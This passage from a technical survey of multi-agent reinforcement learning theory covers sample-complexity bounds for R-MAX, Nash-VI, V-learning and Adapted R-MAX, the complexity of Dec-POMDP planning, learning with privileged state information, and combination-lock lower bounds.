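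This guarantee concerns the rewards earned against the opponent the agent actually meets. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) points out that it does not bound the samples needed to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of independent policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the example, an agent facing an opponent who always plays Left plays Up forever. This satisfies the R-MAX theorem, but the same policy guarantees only 0.1 against a new opponent.

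The agent may also get less reward than it could. Once it knows all four entries, it keeps mixing its actions for an expected reward of 0.39, even if the opponent returns to Left permanently and Up would give 0.6. Brafman and Tennenholtz left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could approach the best reward available against the opponent's actual play.

### Teams that run identical copies

If a central controller chose the joint action for a team with one shared reward, the problem would be an ordinary MDP with A actions, and R-MAX would solve it. Without a controller, each agent has to choose its own action, with no guarantee that the agents' choices will fit together.

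Finding an equilibrium does not guarantee a high reward. In a minimal example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two agents each choose 0 or 1. They earn K if both choose 1, nothing if both choose 0, and −P if they differ. Both choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium however large K is, because an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 0 to −P. The paper also describes a game in which the agents succeed whenever they send the same signal. One training run may settle on always sending 0 and another on always sending 1. Both pairs are optimal, but a pair with one agent from each run earns nothing.

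In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2003) solved the coordination problem by having each agent run its own copy of R-MAX. In an MDP, R-MAX is deterministic once it has a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally good actions. If all agents start with the same model and tie-breaking rule, their copies compute the same joint action, and each agent plays its own part. The agents then see the same reward and next state, so their copies make the same update. No agent needs to observe its partners' actions, because its own copy has already computed them.

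The agents need a common way to name joint actions. The proof first assumes that they share one, then removes this assumption in stages.

1. If the agents share an ordering of all joint actions, the copies stay identical and the single-agent theorem applies directly.
2. An ordering of the agents is enough if everyone knows how many actions each agent has. The joint action (3, 4) then means that the first agent plays its third action and the second its fourth. Neither needs to know what the other's action actually is.
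3. Agents that can see each other's actions can create this ordering themselves. Each first runs through all its actions, which shows the others how many it has. Then each picks an action at random, and the one with the lower number goes first.
4. Agents that know the numbers of actions but can't see each other's choices have to guess. Each picks an ordering at random and runs R-MAX with it for a fixed period, and they repeat this several times.
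5. If they know only an upper limit b on the number of actions, two agents repeat the fourth procedure for each of the b² possible pairs of sizes.
6. If they don't know the mixing time, they try larger and larger values, as in the single-agent case.

The fourth case requires most of the work. Two agents guess compatible orderings half the time. Otherwise, both may believe that they come first, and if R-MAX then selects (3, 4), both play their third action but record the result under (3, 4). For a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires only six trials to make it likely that at least one has a shared ordering and a near-optimal result. Each agent then returns to the ordering that earned the most. A mismatched ordering can earn well by luck, so the agents keep checking the average reward and switch to the next best ordering if it drops.

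The resulting theorem covers teams of two agents that never see each other's actions. With probability at least 1−δ, their average reward comes close to the optimum after polynomially many steps. The theorem assumes that both agents see the state, run the same algorithm, know the highest reward, and can reach any state from any other under every fixed policy. Brafman and Tennenholtz did not know whether the later cases would be efficient in practice. Bab and Brafman afterwards ran experiments on small games.

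The number of orderings grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents have 3,628,800 orderings, and the paper allows a number of trials polynomial in that figure. But if all ten have the same number of actions, it is enough that no two claim the same position, which happens about once in 2,756 trials. The larger burden is the table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Why different observations break the copies

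The method depends on every copy receiving the same data. Suppose two robots each press L or R at every step, and a light is red or green at random. Only the first robot sees the light. Each robot runs R-MAX, treats what it sees as the state, and breaks ties in the order LL, LR, RL, RR. To keep the example short, an entry counts as known after one visit.

At the first step the light is red. Both copies select LL, and the robots receive a reward of 0. At the second step the light is green. The first robot has never tried anything under a green light, so its copy selects LL again and the robot presses L. The second robot's copy has no record of a light. It has already found that LL gives 0, so it selects LR and the second robot presses R.

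The robots have played LR, but the first robot records the result as the reward for LL under a green light. It cannot detect the mistake, and its later plans depend on the false entry. Letting the robots see each other's actions would prevent this error but would not restore coordination, because they would still be planning with different models. Even if both could see the light, they could fail to coordinate for the same reason if each received its own noisy measurement of the reward.

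### The cost of joint actions

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. All the algorithms so far must learn about each one separately. Later papers on Markov games have tried to establish when this is necessary.

For two-player zero-sum games, Liu and colleagues proved a bound for self-play, in which one algorithm controls both players during training. Their algorithm, Nash-VI, is model-based. For every state and joint action it keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the value, and it returns the policies from the episode in which the gap between the two was smallest at the start. If the players have A₁ and A₂ actions, it finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium within about

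H³S·A₁A₂ / ε²

episodes when ε is small. The best earlier bound for a model-based method was larger by a factor of HS. The factor of S disappears because Liu and colleagues add a second bonus, proportional to the expected gap at the next step divided by H. This allows the main bonus to be smaller by a factor of about √S. Because of the division by H, the extra term inflates the estimates by no more than a constant factor over a whole episode.

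Any algorithm needs at least on the order of H³S(A₁+A₂)/ε² episodes, whereas Nash-VI's bound has the product A₁A₂ in place of the sum A₁+A₂. The sum might be enough because checking an equilibrium only requires comparing each player's own alternatives against the other player's fixed policy. If each player has 100 actions, that means 200 comparisons in each state instead of 10,000.

A simulator doesn't by itself remove the dependence on the product of the agents' action counts. Zhang, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, studied the most direct method, which samples every state and joint action equally often and then solves the estimated game. They found that its sample complexity is near-optimal in the number of states, the horizon and the accuracy, but not in the number of actions.

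The product A₁A₂ is unavoidable, however, if the learner must explore before it sees the rewards. Liu and colleagues proved that any such algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S·A₁A₂/ε² episodes in the worst case. An algorithm can replace the product with the sum A₁ + A₂ only if it uses the rewards to decide which actions to try.

### V-learning and weaker equilibria

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) removes the product of the agents' action counts from the sample bound by not estimating values for joint actions. For each state and step, each agent stores one value and runs a separate bandit algorithm that learns how often to play each of its own actions. After acting, the agent gives the bandit algorithm for that state and step the reward it received plus its estimate of the next state's value. Because the other agents are also learning, the return from the same action can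 change over time. V-learning therefore uses bandit algorithms whose regret bounds hold for any sequence of rewards, including one chosen by an adversary. No agent has to see the others' actions or know how many other agents there are.

With more than two players, or rewards that don't sum to zero, the method finds equilibria weaker than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal gives each agent a recommended action, and no agent can gain by using its recommendation to choose a different action. A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. Low regret leads naturally to this second condition because it means that no fixed alternative would have done much better against what the others played.

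V-learning needs about H⁵S·A_max/ε² episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium and H⁵S·A_max²/ε² to find a correlated one, where A_max is the largest number of actions any one agent has. The number of agents appears only inside a logarithm. In two-player zero-sum games, the first bound also covers Nash equilibria. It has two more factors of H than Nash-VI's bound, so with ten steps per episode, it is lower only if both players have more than 100 actions.

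V-learning's output policy is also awkward to use. The agents have to share a random seed at the start of an episode and use it at each step to pick a policy from some earlier training episode, so they have to store their training history.

The weaker goal is essential for many-player games in general, because the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium grows as A_max^n, according to a result cited in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025). Models can still be useful for the weaker goal. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes Q-FTRL, a model-based method that uses a simulator but chooses its samples adaptively, separately from each agent's point of view. The number of samples it needs depends on the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 for ten agents with five actions each.

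The table compares the bounds for those ten agents in a game with ten states, ten steps and ε = 1, again without constants and logarithms. Its bounds are measured in single steps, so those given above in episodes are multiplied by H. ΠAᵢ and ΣAᵢ are the product and the sum of the agents' action counts.

| Method | What it finds | Formula | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-player version of Nash-VI | Any of the three equilibria | H⁵S²·ΠAᵢ/ε² | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
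| Equal sampling with a simulator | Nash or coarse correlated | H⁴S·ΠAᵢ/ε² | 1 × 10¹² |
| V-learning | Correlated | H⁶S·A_max²/ε² | 3 × 10⁸ |
| V-learning | Coarse correlated | H⁶S·A_max/ε² | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Q-FTRL with a simulator | Coarse correlated | H⁴S·ΣAᵢ/ε² | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Lower limit with a simulator | Nash or coarse correlated | H⁴S·A_max/ε² | 5 × 10⁵ |

The lower rows are of little help to a team that wants the best joint policy. Suppose a combination lock has ten dials, each with five settings and each controlled by one agent. One of the 9,765,625 combinations pays 1 and the rest pay 0, so any learner needs almost five million tries on average to find the winning one. But leaving every dial on its first setting is a Nash equilibrium that pays 0 if the winning combination differs on at least two dials. V-learning could return that equilibrium immediately and still satisfy its guarantee.

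The same argument works in general, because splitting each action into parts turns any MDP with A actions into a team problem. The single-agent lower bound of H³SA/ε² episodes therefore applies to teams, with A equal to the number of joint actions. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) shows that learners can find Nash equilibria in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks what every agent gains by changing its own policy, using a number of episodes that grows only mildly with the number of agents. Teams belong to this class, but the guarantee is again for an equilibrium, which may be far below the optimum.

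A team can avoid needing exponentially many samples if the problem has the right structure. In the switch riddle, only four joint actions matter in each state, however many prisoners there are, and an algorithm given this information doesn't need to try the other combinations.

### Where the bounds stand in 2026

With a simulator, the upper bound for coarse correlated equilibria still exceeds the lower bound because it depends on the sum of the action counts instead of the largest one, a factor of ten in the example. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that the lower bound is tight. Without a simulator, V-learning already has the best possible dependence on A_max for coarse correlated equilibria, but the powers of H are still too high. For correlated equilibria, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) gives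 a bound of the same order as the one from 2021, H⁵S·A_max²/ε² episodes.

Researchers have also removed the product of the agents' action counts from sample bounds for robust games, in which a policy must perform well even if the real transition probabilities differ somewhat from those in training. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound of about S·A_max·H⁵D⁴/ε⁴ simulator samples, where D is at most H and shrinks as the allowed difference grows. However, halving ε multiplies this bound by 16, compared with four for the other methods here.

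R-MAX assumes that the learner sees the opponent's actions after they are taken. If those actions stay hidden and the opponent can change its policy at will, the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in H to match the best fixed policy in hindsight. It can still approach the value of the game. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, proved that regret against that value need grow only as √K over K episodes, compared with K^(2/3) for earlier methods.

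Those earlier methods, which resemble V-learning, can react too slowly. Suppose the learner loses nothing in a state for 990,000 episodes, and then the opponent makes it lose 1 per visit for the last 10,000. A running average of the loss never rises above 0.01. Over those last episodes, the estimates passed back to the previous step add up to at most 100, while the learner loses 10,000. The new algorithm avoids this by keeping a large collection of guesses, each assigning values to all states, and scoring each guess on whole episodes. It is not computationally efficient. For a game with two states at each of ten steps, played for 1,000 episodes, the proof allows for a collection of about 10⁸⁰ guesses.

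## A proof for teams whose training reveals the state

Identical copies of R-MAX diverge once the agents observe different things. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using one learner for the whole team, with centralised training and decentralised execution. They call the algorithm Adapted R-MAX and present it as an idealised counterpart of MARCO, the neural-network method in the same paper.

### How the algorithm works

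1. For every state and joint action, the learner counts the tries, adds up the rewards and counts how often each next state followed. It also notes the joint observation (one observation for each agent) that each state produces.
2. A pair of state and joint action becomes known after m tries. The learner builds a model of the whole Dec-POMDP in which known pairs have their observed average rewards and transition frequencies. An unknown pair pays the highest reward, 1, and leaves the state as it was.
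3. The learner evaluates every possible joint policy by simulating episodes in this model, and selects the best.
4. The agents follow that joint policy in the real environment, each acting on its own history, until another pair becomes known. The learner then returns to step 2.

The theorem measures a joint policy by its expected discounted reward per episode, which is at most Vmax = 1/(1−γ). It says that there is a threshold m of the order of

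(S + ln(SA/δ))·Vmax² / (ε²(1−γ)²)

for which, with probability at least 1−δ, the team's joint policy is within 2ε of the best decentralised one in all but about

SA·(S + ln(SA/δ))·Vmax³·ln(1/δ) / ((1−γ)²ε³)

episodes, up to a constant. Without the logarithms this is S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁵). The 2009 bound for R-MAX with a single agent has one more factor of 1/(1−γ), because it counts bad steps instead of bad episodes. By this measure, a team whose members see almost nothing needs about as many samples as a controller who sees the state and chooses every joint action. A is still the number of joint actions, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents.

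The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The states, actions and observations are finite in number, and the learner can store a table of them.
- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- Every episode ends after H steps.
- The state determines the joint observation, with no randomness.
- The learner can record the state during training.

The last assumption is slightly weaker than it looks. The agents never act on the recorded state, even in training, and the learner uses it only for counting, so the learner needs the states the team passed through only after each episode ends.

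### One model for every joint policy

The switch riddle has 4^3276 joint policies, so a learner that tried each one in the environment would need at least that many episodes. Adapted R-MAX evaluates them only in its model, so the model must be accurate for all of them at once.

After m tries of every pair in question, standard inequalities limit the error in each average reward to

ε_R = √(ln(4SA/δ) / 2m)

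and the sum of the errors in each transition distribution to

ε_P = √((2/m)·ln[(2^S − 2)·2SA/δ]).

The proof divides the failure probability δ among 2SA estimates, one reward and one distribution for each state-action pair. The joint policies don't appear in the formulas because an estimate's accuracy doesn't depend on which policy it is later used to evaluate.

The proof must still show that accurate tables give accurate values even for policies that depend on long histories. Zhang and colleagues treat the complete history of states and joint actions as the state of a much larger process. Each step adds one joint action and one next state to the history, so the probability of moving from one history to the next is an entry in the ordinary transition table. The larger process has an enormous number of states, but its transition errors are the same as those of the small table. A decentralised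 joint policy is one way of choosing joint actions from these histories, because the observation function maps the states to what each agent saw, and each agent's policy uses that to choose its action.

Let Δ be the largest difference between a joint policy's value in the real problem and in the model, starting from any history. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The transition errors add at most γ·ε_P·Vmax/2. (The factor of a half comes from measuring future values from the midpoint of their range, which changes nothing because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.) Any remaining difference comes from the next history onwards, where it is again at most Δ but discounted by γ. Therefore

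Δ ≤ ε_R + γ·ε_P·Vmax/2 + γΔ,

which gives

Δ ≤ (ε_R + γ·ε_P·Vmax/2) / (1−γ).

This is the simulation lemma for Dec-POMDPs, and it holds for every joint policy with the same Δ.

The threshold m includes the factor S because whole distributions must be accurate. For a single agent that sees the state, later algorithms removed this factor by accounting for only the few value functions that could arise. Covering the riddle's joint policies one by one would replace S with the logarithm of their number, which is about 4,500. The riddle has only 24 states, so requiring accuracy for whole distributions gives a smaller threshold here.

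### Two steps that need repair

The rest of the proof follows the chain of inequalities for a single agent, but two of its steps do not hold as written.

The first concerns the best achievable value, which the proof needs to be nearly the same in the optimistic model as in its exact version, which has the true probabilities for known pairs. Zhang and colleagues derive this from the Bellman optimality operator, which computes the best value by choosing the best joint action separately after every history of states. This gives the value for a controller who sees everything. Such a controller would still earn 20/27 in the riddle if the light switch were broken, but no team of prisoners could earn that much.

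The conclusion is still correct, and it follows from the simulation lemma. The best decentralised joint policy in one model has a value at most Δ lower in the other model, so the best decentralised value there is also at most Δ lower. The same argument works with the models swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most Δ, and the operator is unnecessary.

The second problem is in the algorithm. Contrary to a claim in the proof, a joint policy may do worse in the optimistic model than in reality. An unknown action leaves the state unchanged in the model, and a policy that depends on the history may then choose a known action with a low reward. An agent that sees the state can avoid this by repeating the unknown action and collecting the highest reward each time, but an agent that doesn't know its state may be unable to do so without losing reward in other states.

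In one example, an agent has two buttons, X and Y, acts for two steps, and sees nothing. The episode starts in state U with probability 0.2 and in state V with probability 0.8.

- If it presses Y first, it gets 0, and then 0.7 whichever button it presses.
- If it presses X first in V, it gets 0, and then 0.5 for Y or 0 for X.
- If it presses X first in U, it gets 1, and then 1 for Y or 0 for X.

Suppose the learner knows everything it needs except what X does in U. The table shows the value of each plan, ignoring the discount.

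| Plan | In reality | In the published model | If unknown pairs lead to a best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| X, then X | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y, then either | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the published model, playing "X, then Y" from U earns 1 for pressing X, leaves the state at U, and then earns 0 for pressing Y. The learner therefore prefers to start with Y. It never presses X first again, never finds out what X does in U, and falls 0.1 short in every later episode. For ε below 0.05, the number of bad episodes has no limit.

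This situation is also likely to arise. The learner needs about 2m episodes that start with X in V to learn both follow-ups. U occurs a quarter as often as V, so by then the learner has tried X in U only about m/2 times. Adding a second agent whose only button has no effect turns the example into a team problem.

The original R-MAX avoids the difficulty by sending unknown pairs to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward whatever the agents do. With this change, every joint policy is at least as good in the model as in reality, and the theorem's bound holds. The last column of the table shows that the learner then tries X again.

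Simulating episodes to evaluate joint policies introduces another error, which the proof leaves out. For all the estimates to be accurate at once, the number of simulated episodes per policy has to grow with the logarithm of the number of policies. These episodes require computation but no samples from the environment. If the model is finite, the learner could instead calculate the values exactly.

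### What random observations would add

With deterministic observations, one visit to a state reveals what every agent sees there. Most sensors are noisy, though, and the theorem does not cover noisy observations. This excludes even Dec-Tiger, the standard test problem for planners, which has only two states. In Dec-Tiger, two agents stand in front of two doors, one hiding a treasure and the other a tiger. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen, and what it hears is sometimes wrong.

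The proof extends fairly easily. The history must now include the observations, and the error at each step is at most ε_P + ε_O, where ε_O is the error in the estimated distribution of joint observations. There are O^n joint observations, so the learner needs on the order of O^n/ε_O² visits to a state to estimate their distribution there. The S in the threshold m roughly becomes S + O^n.

The number of joint observations adds a second exponential dependence on the number of agents, in addition to the one from joint actions. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) uses a version of the tiger problem for n agents, with 3^n joint actions and 2^n joint observations. Ten agents have 59,049 joint actions and 1,024 joint observations, although there are still only two states. If the agents' hearing errors are independent, the learner can estimate a separate observation table for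 each agent, which removes the exponential dependence due to joint observations but not the one due to joint actions.

### Where the difficulty went

Step 3 of the algorithm considers every joint policy. With O possible observations, an agent that acts H times can have (O^H − 1)/(O − 1) observation histories when it acts, counting the empty one at the start, and its policy needs an action for each. In Dec-Tiger, each agent has seven histories for three steps and 15 for four. With three actions and two agents, the number of joint policies grows as follows.

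| Steps | Joint policies | Time at a million policies per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3^14, about 4.8 million | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 3^30, about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 years |
| 5 | 3^62, about 4 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁶ years |

Adapted R-MAX may have to repeat this search each time a pair becomes known, or up to 18 times in Dec-Tiger, which has two states and nine joint actions.

A cleverer search helps, but only so much in the worst case. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for two or more agents is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP, for "nondeterministic exponential time", is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. For a Dec-POMDP, the question is whether some joint policy earns at least a given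 amount, and the proof is the policy itself. The full policy has exponentially many entries, and a computer can work out its value by following exponentially many histories. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

To prove this last part, Bernstein and colleagues translated a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a square board can be covered with given types of tile so that all neighbours match. In the team version, each of two agents is told one location on the board and has to name a tile for it without knowing the other agent's location. The agents can be sure of passing the checks on their tiles only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole board beforehand. The board can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle, because a 31-digit number is enough to specify a board with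 10³⁰ squares on each side.

It follows that no polynomial-time planner exists for the general problem, whereas the same claim about an NP-complete problem would rest on an unproved conjecture. If NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most complexity theorists believe, the worst case takes even longer than exponential time. Planning takes polynomial time in an MDP and is PSPACE-complete in a POMDP, where it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

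The hardness remains even if the agents' observations together reveal the state, since each agent still has to act without the others' observations. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) shows that it also remains if the team accepts a nearly optimal joint policy. Planning is easier when the agents are independent. In one class of problems that Amato and colleagues list, each agent sees its own part of the state and does not affect what happens to the others. Planning is then NP-complete if the rewards connect the agents and takes polynomial time otherwise.

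### What planners can do

Particular problems can be much easier than the worst case, and planners now do much better than exhaustive search. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, build a joint policy one decision at a time, keep only the most promising partial policies, and let each agent remember only its last few observations. They also calculate an upper limit on the value of any joint policy by evaluating an easier problem in which the agents learn the state every few steps. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable value, so the easier problem's value is at least as high as the real one's. Their method handles horizons more than ten times as long as exact planners can. In a problem where two robots push boxes for up to 100 steps, the policies it finds are within 1% of the upper limit.

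*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) gives each agent a small number of memory states instead of a history. Its algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time, holding the others fixed, until no agent can improve alone. This takes polynomial time but may end at a local optimum. To avoid poor local optima, the algorithm gives extra weight to high rewards at the start and changes each policy gradually. In Dec-Tiger over 100 steps, it earns 120.3 with both techniques. With neither, it earns −200, the same as a team that only listens.

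The table compares the total rewards of these two planners and FB-HSVI, an older planner that searches for policies within a chosen distance of the optimum.

| Problem | Steps | FB-HSVI | Koops and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues, two memory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots | 2,000 | not reported | 6,154.94 | 6,154.56 |
| Box pushing | 50 | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 1,192.46 |
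| Mars rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 252.63 |

No planner is best on every problem, and planners reach the longest horizons on problems that need little memory. For box pushing over 100 steps, Sinha and colleagues found that agents with no memory earn 2,229 and agents with four memory states earn 2,421. In Dec-Tiger, the same comparison gives −123 and 152. They conclude that the number of states and actions is a poor guide to how hard a Dec-POMDP is, and that the field needs test problems in which memory matters more. The switch riddle would qualify, since a returning visitor has to remember that he has been in the room before.

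The sample-complexity theorem still holds with an approximate planner if its joint policy is always within η of the best one in the optimistic model, but 2ε becomes 2ε + η. An upper bound of the kind that Koops and colleagues calculate gives a value for η after each search. If the planner guarantees only a local optimum, there is no known value for η and the theorem's guarantee is lost, even if the planner usually does well.

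### States revealed after each episode

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, studied a single agent that acts on its observations and learns the true states only after the episode ends. One of their examples is a data centre that assigns jobs to servers, where the running time of each job is known only after it finishes.

Their algorithm, HOP-B, estimates the transition and observation probabilities from counts. In place of R-MAX's sharp threshold it adds two bonuses to the reward. One shrinks as the agent tries an action in a state more often, and covers uncertainty about the next state. The other shrinks as the agent visits the state more often, and covers uncertainty about what it will observe there. The algorithm then asks a planner for the best history-based policy in the estimated POMDP. It finds an ε-optimal policy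 within about

(SOH⁵ + SAH⁴) / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithms and terms that matter less when ε is small.

Observations can be random here, and their number is multiplied only by S in the bound because an observation depends on the state and not on the action that follows, so every visit to a state helps estimate its observation probabilities. The leading terms are also linear in S, whereas Adapted R-MAX has S². Lee and colleagues achieve this by bounding the error in the relevant values instead of the error in every distribution, as researchers did for MDPs. This takes more care with hidden states because the values depend on whole histories, while the bonuses depend only on counts for states.

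They also proved that any algorithm needs at least on the order of SO/ε² episodes. Their hard problem consists of many small decisions. In each, the agent lands in one of two hidden states with equal probability, and the right action depends on which. The two states produce the same observations with slightly different frequencies, so the agent has to learn which state makes each observation more likely. In the worst case, a simulator that displays the state at every step gives no statistical advantage over a record of the states that arrives after the episode, because the finished policy must still interpret the observations without seeing the states.

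If the earlier problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 1 also has five possible observations, HOP-B's formula gives about 5 million episodes, compared with 20,000 for MVP, which observes the state. Most of the difference comes from the higher powers of H, which Lee and colleagues expect future work to reduce.

The second algorithm, HOP-V, replaces the tables with a finite list of candidate models, one of which must be exactly right, and discards those that fit the data poorly. It needs about AH⁵d·ln(N/δ)/ε² episodes, where N is the number of candidates and the rank d measures how many underlying factors determine the transitions. Neither S nor O appears in the bound, so both can be infinite. This removes the assumption about the size of the state space but adds the assumption that the list contains the true model, which nobody can check in practice when the candidates are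 neural networks.

Both algorithms rely on a subroutine for the hard computation. HOP-B needs a planner that solves any POMDP exactly, while HOP-V has to find the best combination of policy and model, which is at least as hard.

### Using the recorded state to save computation

Engineers train robots in simulators with methods that do not call an exact planner. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines when those methods have guarantees. Privileged information is anything available only in training, such as the state or the other agents' observations.

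In expert distillation, a common method, the engineer first trains an expert that sees the state, which is an ordinary MDP problem, and then trains a student to imitate the expert from observations alone. This fails in the switch riddle because an expert that sees the state never needs the light. Prisoners who imitate it won't touch the switch either, so the light carries no information. Cai and colleagues proved that distillation can fail even with unlimited data, in a problem with one step, two states, two observations and two actions.

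Distillation works if the agent's history always determines the state, which Cai and colleagues call the deterministic filter condition. The agent may need a very long history to work out the state, but during training the learner also sees the previous state. It only has to learn a table with SAO entries that gives the current state for each combination of previous state, action and new observation. The numbers of episodes and computing steps are then both polynomial.

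For several agents, Cai and colleagues require each agent's own information to determine the state. They proved that if only the agents' combined information determines it, computing even a coarse correlated equilibrium is still PSPACE-hard. The riddle does not meet their condition, because a prisoner in his cell cannot tell who is in the room.

The other common method is the asymmetric actor-critic. A "critic" with access to the state estimates how good each action is, and an "actor" with access only to the history uses these estimates to improve its policy. The usual version updates the policy only for histories that occur in its sampled episodes, so the number of samples grows in step with the computation. Because planning is computationally hard, this version must also need more than polynomially many samples under standard assumptions. Cai and colleagues again separate the number of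 samples from the amount of computation. They first use the recorded states to learn how likely each state is after a given short history, then update the policy for all short histories at once, including those that never occurred in the samples.

This version needs a polynomial number of episodes and quasi-polynomial computation, meaning that the exponent grows slowly with the size of the problem. It assumes that observations are informative to a degree κ between 0 and 1, so that if two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, their predictions about the next observation differ by at least κ times that amount. The short histories must cover on the order of κ⁻⁴·ln(SH/ε) steps. With κ = 0.5, S = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 110 steps, ignoring constants, while the episode has only 10. Using short histories therefore saves computation only when episodes are much longer.

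Cai and colleagues extend the method to several agents. Their sample bound is about H⁴SAO/ε² episodes for learning the policies, where O is the number of joint observations, plus a polynomial number for learning the beliefs. For teams, the result has two important limits. It guarantees only an equilibrium, and it requires the agents to share enough information that what they jointly know about the state does not depend on their past policies. The riddle does not meet this requirement, because what the prisoners can infer from a light that is on depends on what they agreed it would mean.

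Adapted R-MAX gives a polynomial sample bound for teams that have to invent such a code, but these results provide no efficient way to find the policy.

### When someone can record the state

A simulator must track the state to run, so recording it takes little extra work. Recent work on robots relies on this. *PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy in simulation with help from a planner that had access to the state, then ran it on a real four-legged robot in a space full of obstacles. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used privileged information to train a learned model and a policy for tasks with safety constraints, and reports better results than existing safe methods.

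*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) uses simulated walking tasks to compare distillation, in which a student imitates an expert that sees the state, with ordinary learning from observations. Which method did better depended mainly on how random the hidden dynamics were, so access to the state does not by itself determine which to use. Training the expert with extra motor noise sometimes made it a better teacher, even though the student's own task had no such noise.

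Policies from a simulator also inherit its errors. Suppose the simulator has the right rewards, but the errors in its transition probabilities add up to 0.01 for each state and joint action. By the simulation lemma, a joint policy's real value could then differ from its simulated value by up to 0.45 out of a maximum of 10 when γ = 0.9, and by up to 49.5 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but running more simulated episodes does not reduce them.

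Outside simulators, the state is sometimes available during training, but getting it takes extra equipment or waiting. A laboratory can track robots with a motion-capture system that they will not have later, and the data centre can recover the state once its jobs finish. The theorems assume that such records are exact, and Cai and colleagues leave open what happens if the records are delayed, incomplete or biased. A learner that uses a table must also recognise when a state recurs, and exact positions measured by cameras almost never repeat.

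In other cases, training never reveals the state. A doctor may never learn what a patient's condition was at each visit, and a negotiator doesn't find out afterwards what the other side was prepared to accept. Samples tend to be hard to collect in such settings, so a bound on their number would be especially useful. In a simulator that displays the state, another million episodes may take only a few hours of computing.

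## Exponential sample costs when the state stays hidden

If training never reveals the state, no algorithm has a polynomial sample bound that holds for every problem. This is true even for a single agent, and the standard proof uses a combination lock.

### The combination lock

Consider a combination lock with A buttons, where the learner presses one button at each of H steps. One secret sequence opens the lock and gives a reward of 1, while all others give 0. Before the episode ends, the learner's observations don't depend on whether its presses have been right. As a POMDP, the lock has two hidden states per step, "right so far" and "already wrong". A wrong press moves it to "already wrong", where it stays for the rest of the episode.

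Until the learner opens the lock, every episode returns blank observations and a reward of 0. Its next attempt can therefore depend only on its earlier attempts and its own randomness, so it could just as well choose all its attempts in advance. If the secret is equally likely to be any of the A^H sequences, the first K attempts include it with probability at most K/A^H. Even a learner that never repeats an attempt needs about A^H/2 episodes on average. Because this average is taken over all secrets, every algorithm does no better than the average on at least one lock.

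For a team, A is the number of joint actions. In the table, each agent has two buttons, and the last column shows what happens if the state is recorded. The record of a failed episode shows where the sequence first went wrong. This rules out one joint action at that step, so the team can fail at most H(A−1) times.

| Agents | Joint actions | Sequences, 10 steps | Sequences, 20 steps | Most failures over 20 steps with states recorded |
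|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 60 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 140 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 620 |

The last column grows exponentially with the number of agents, as does every bound that counts joint actions. Hiding the state adds exponential growth with the number of steps.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved the bound for a noisy lock, where the right sequence gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε and every other sequence does so with probability ½. Finding the right sequence is equivalent to finding the best of A^H slot machines, each of which takes on the order of 1/ε² plays to test, as in the lower bound for MDPs. With fewer than about A^H/(72ε²) episodes, any learner has at least a one-in-three chance of returning a wrong sequence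 on some lock. For four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that threshold is about 1.5 million episodes.

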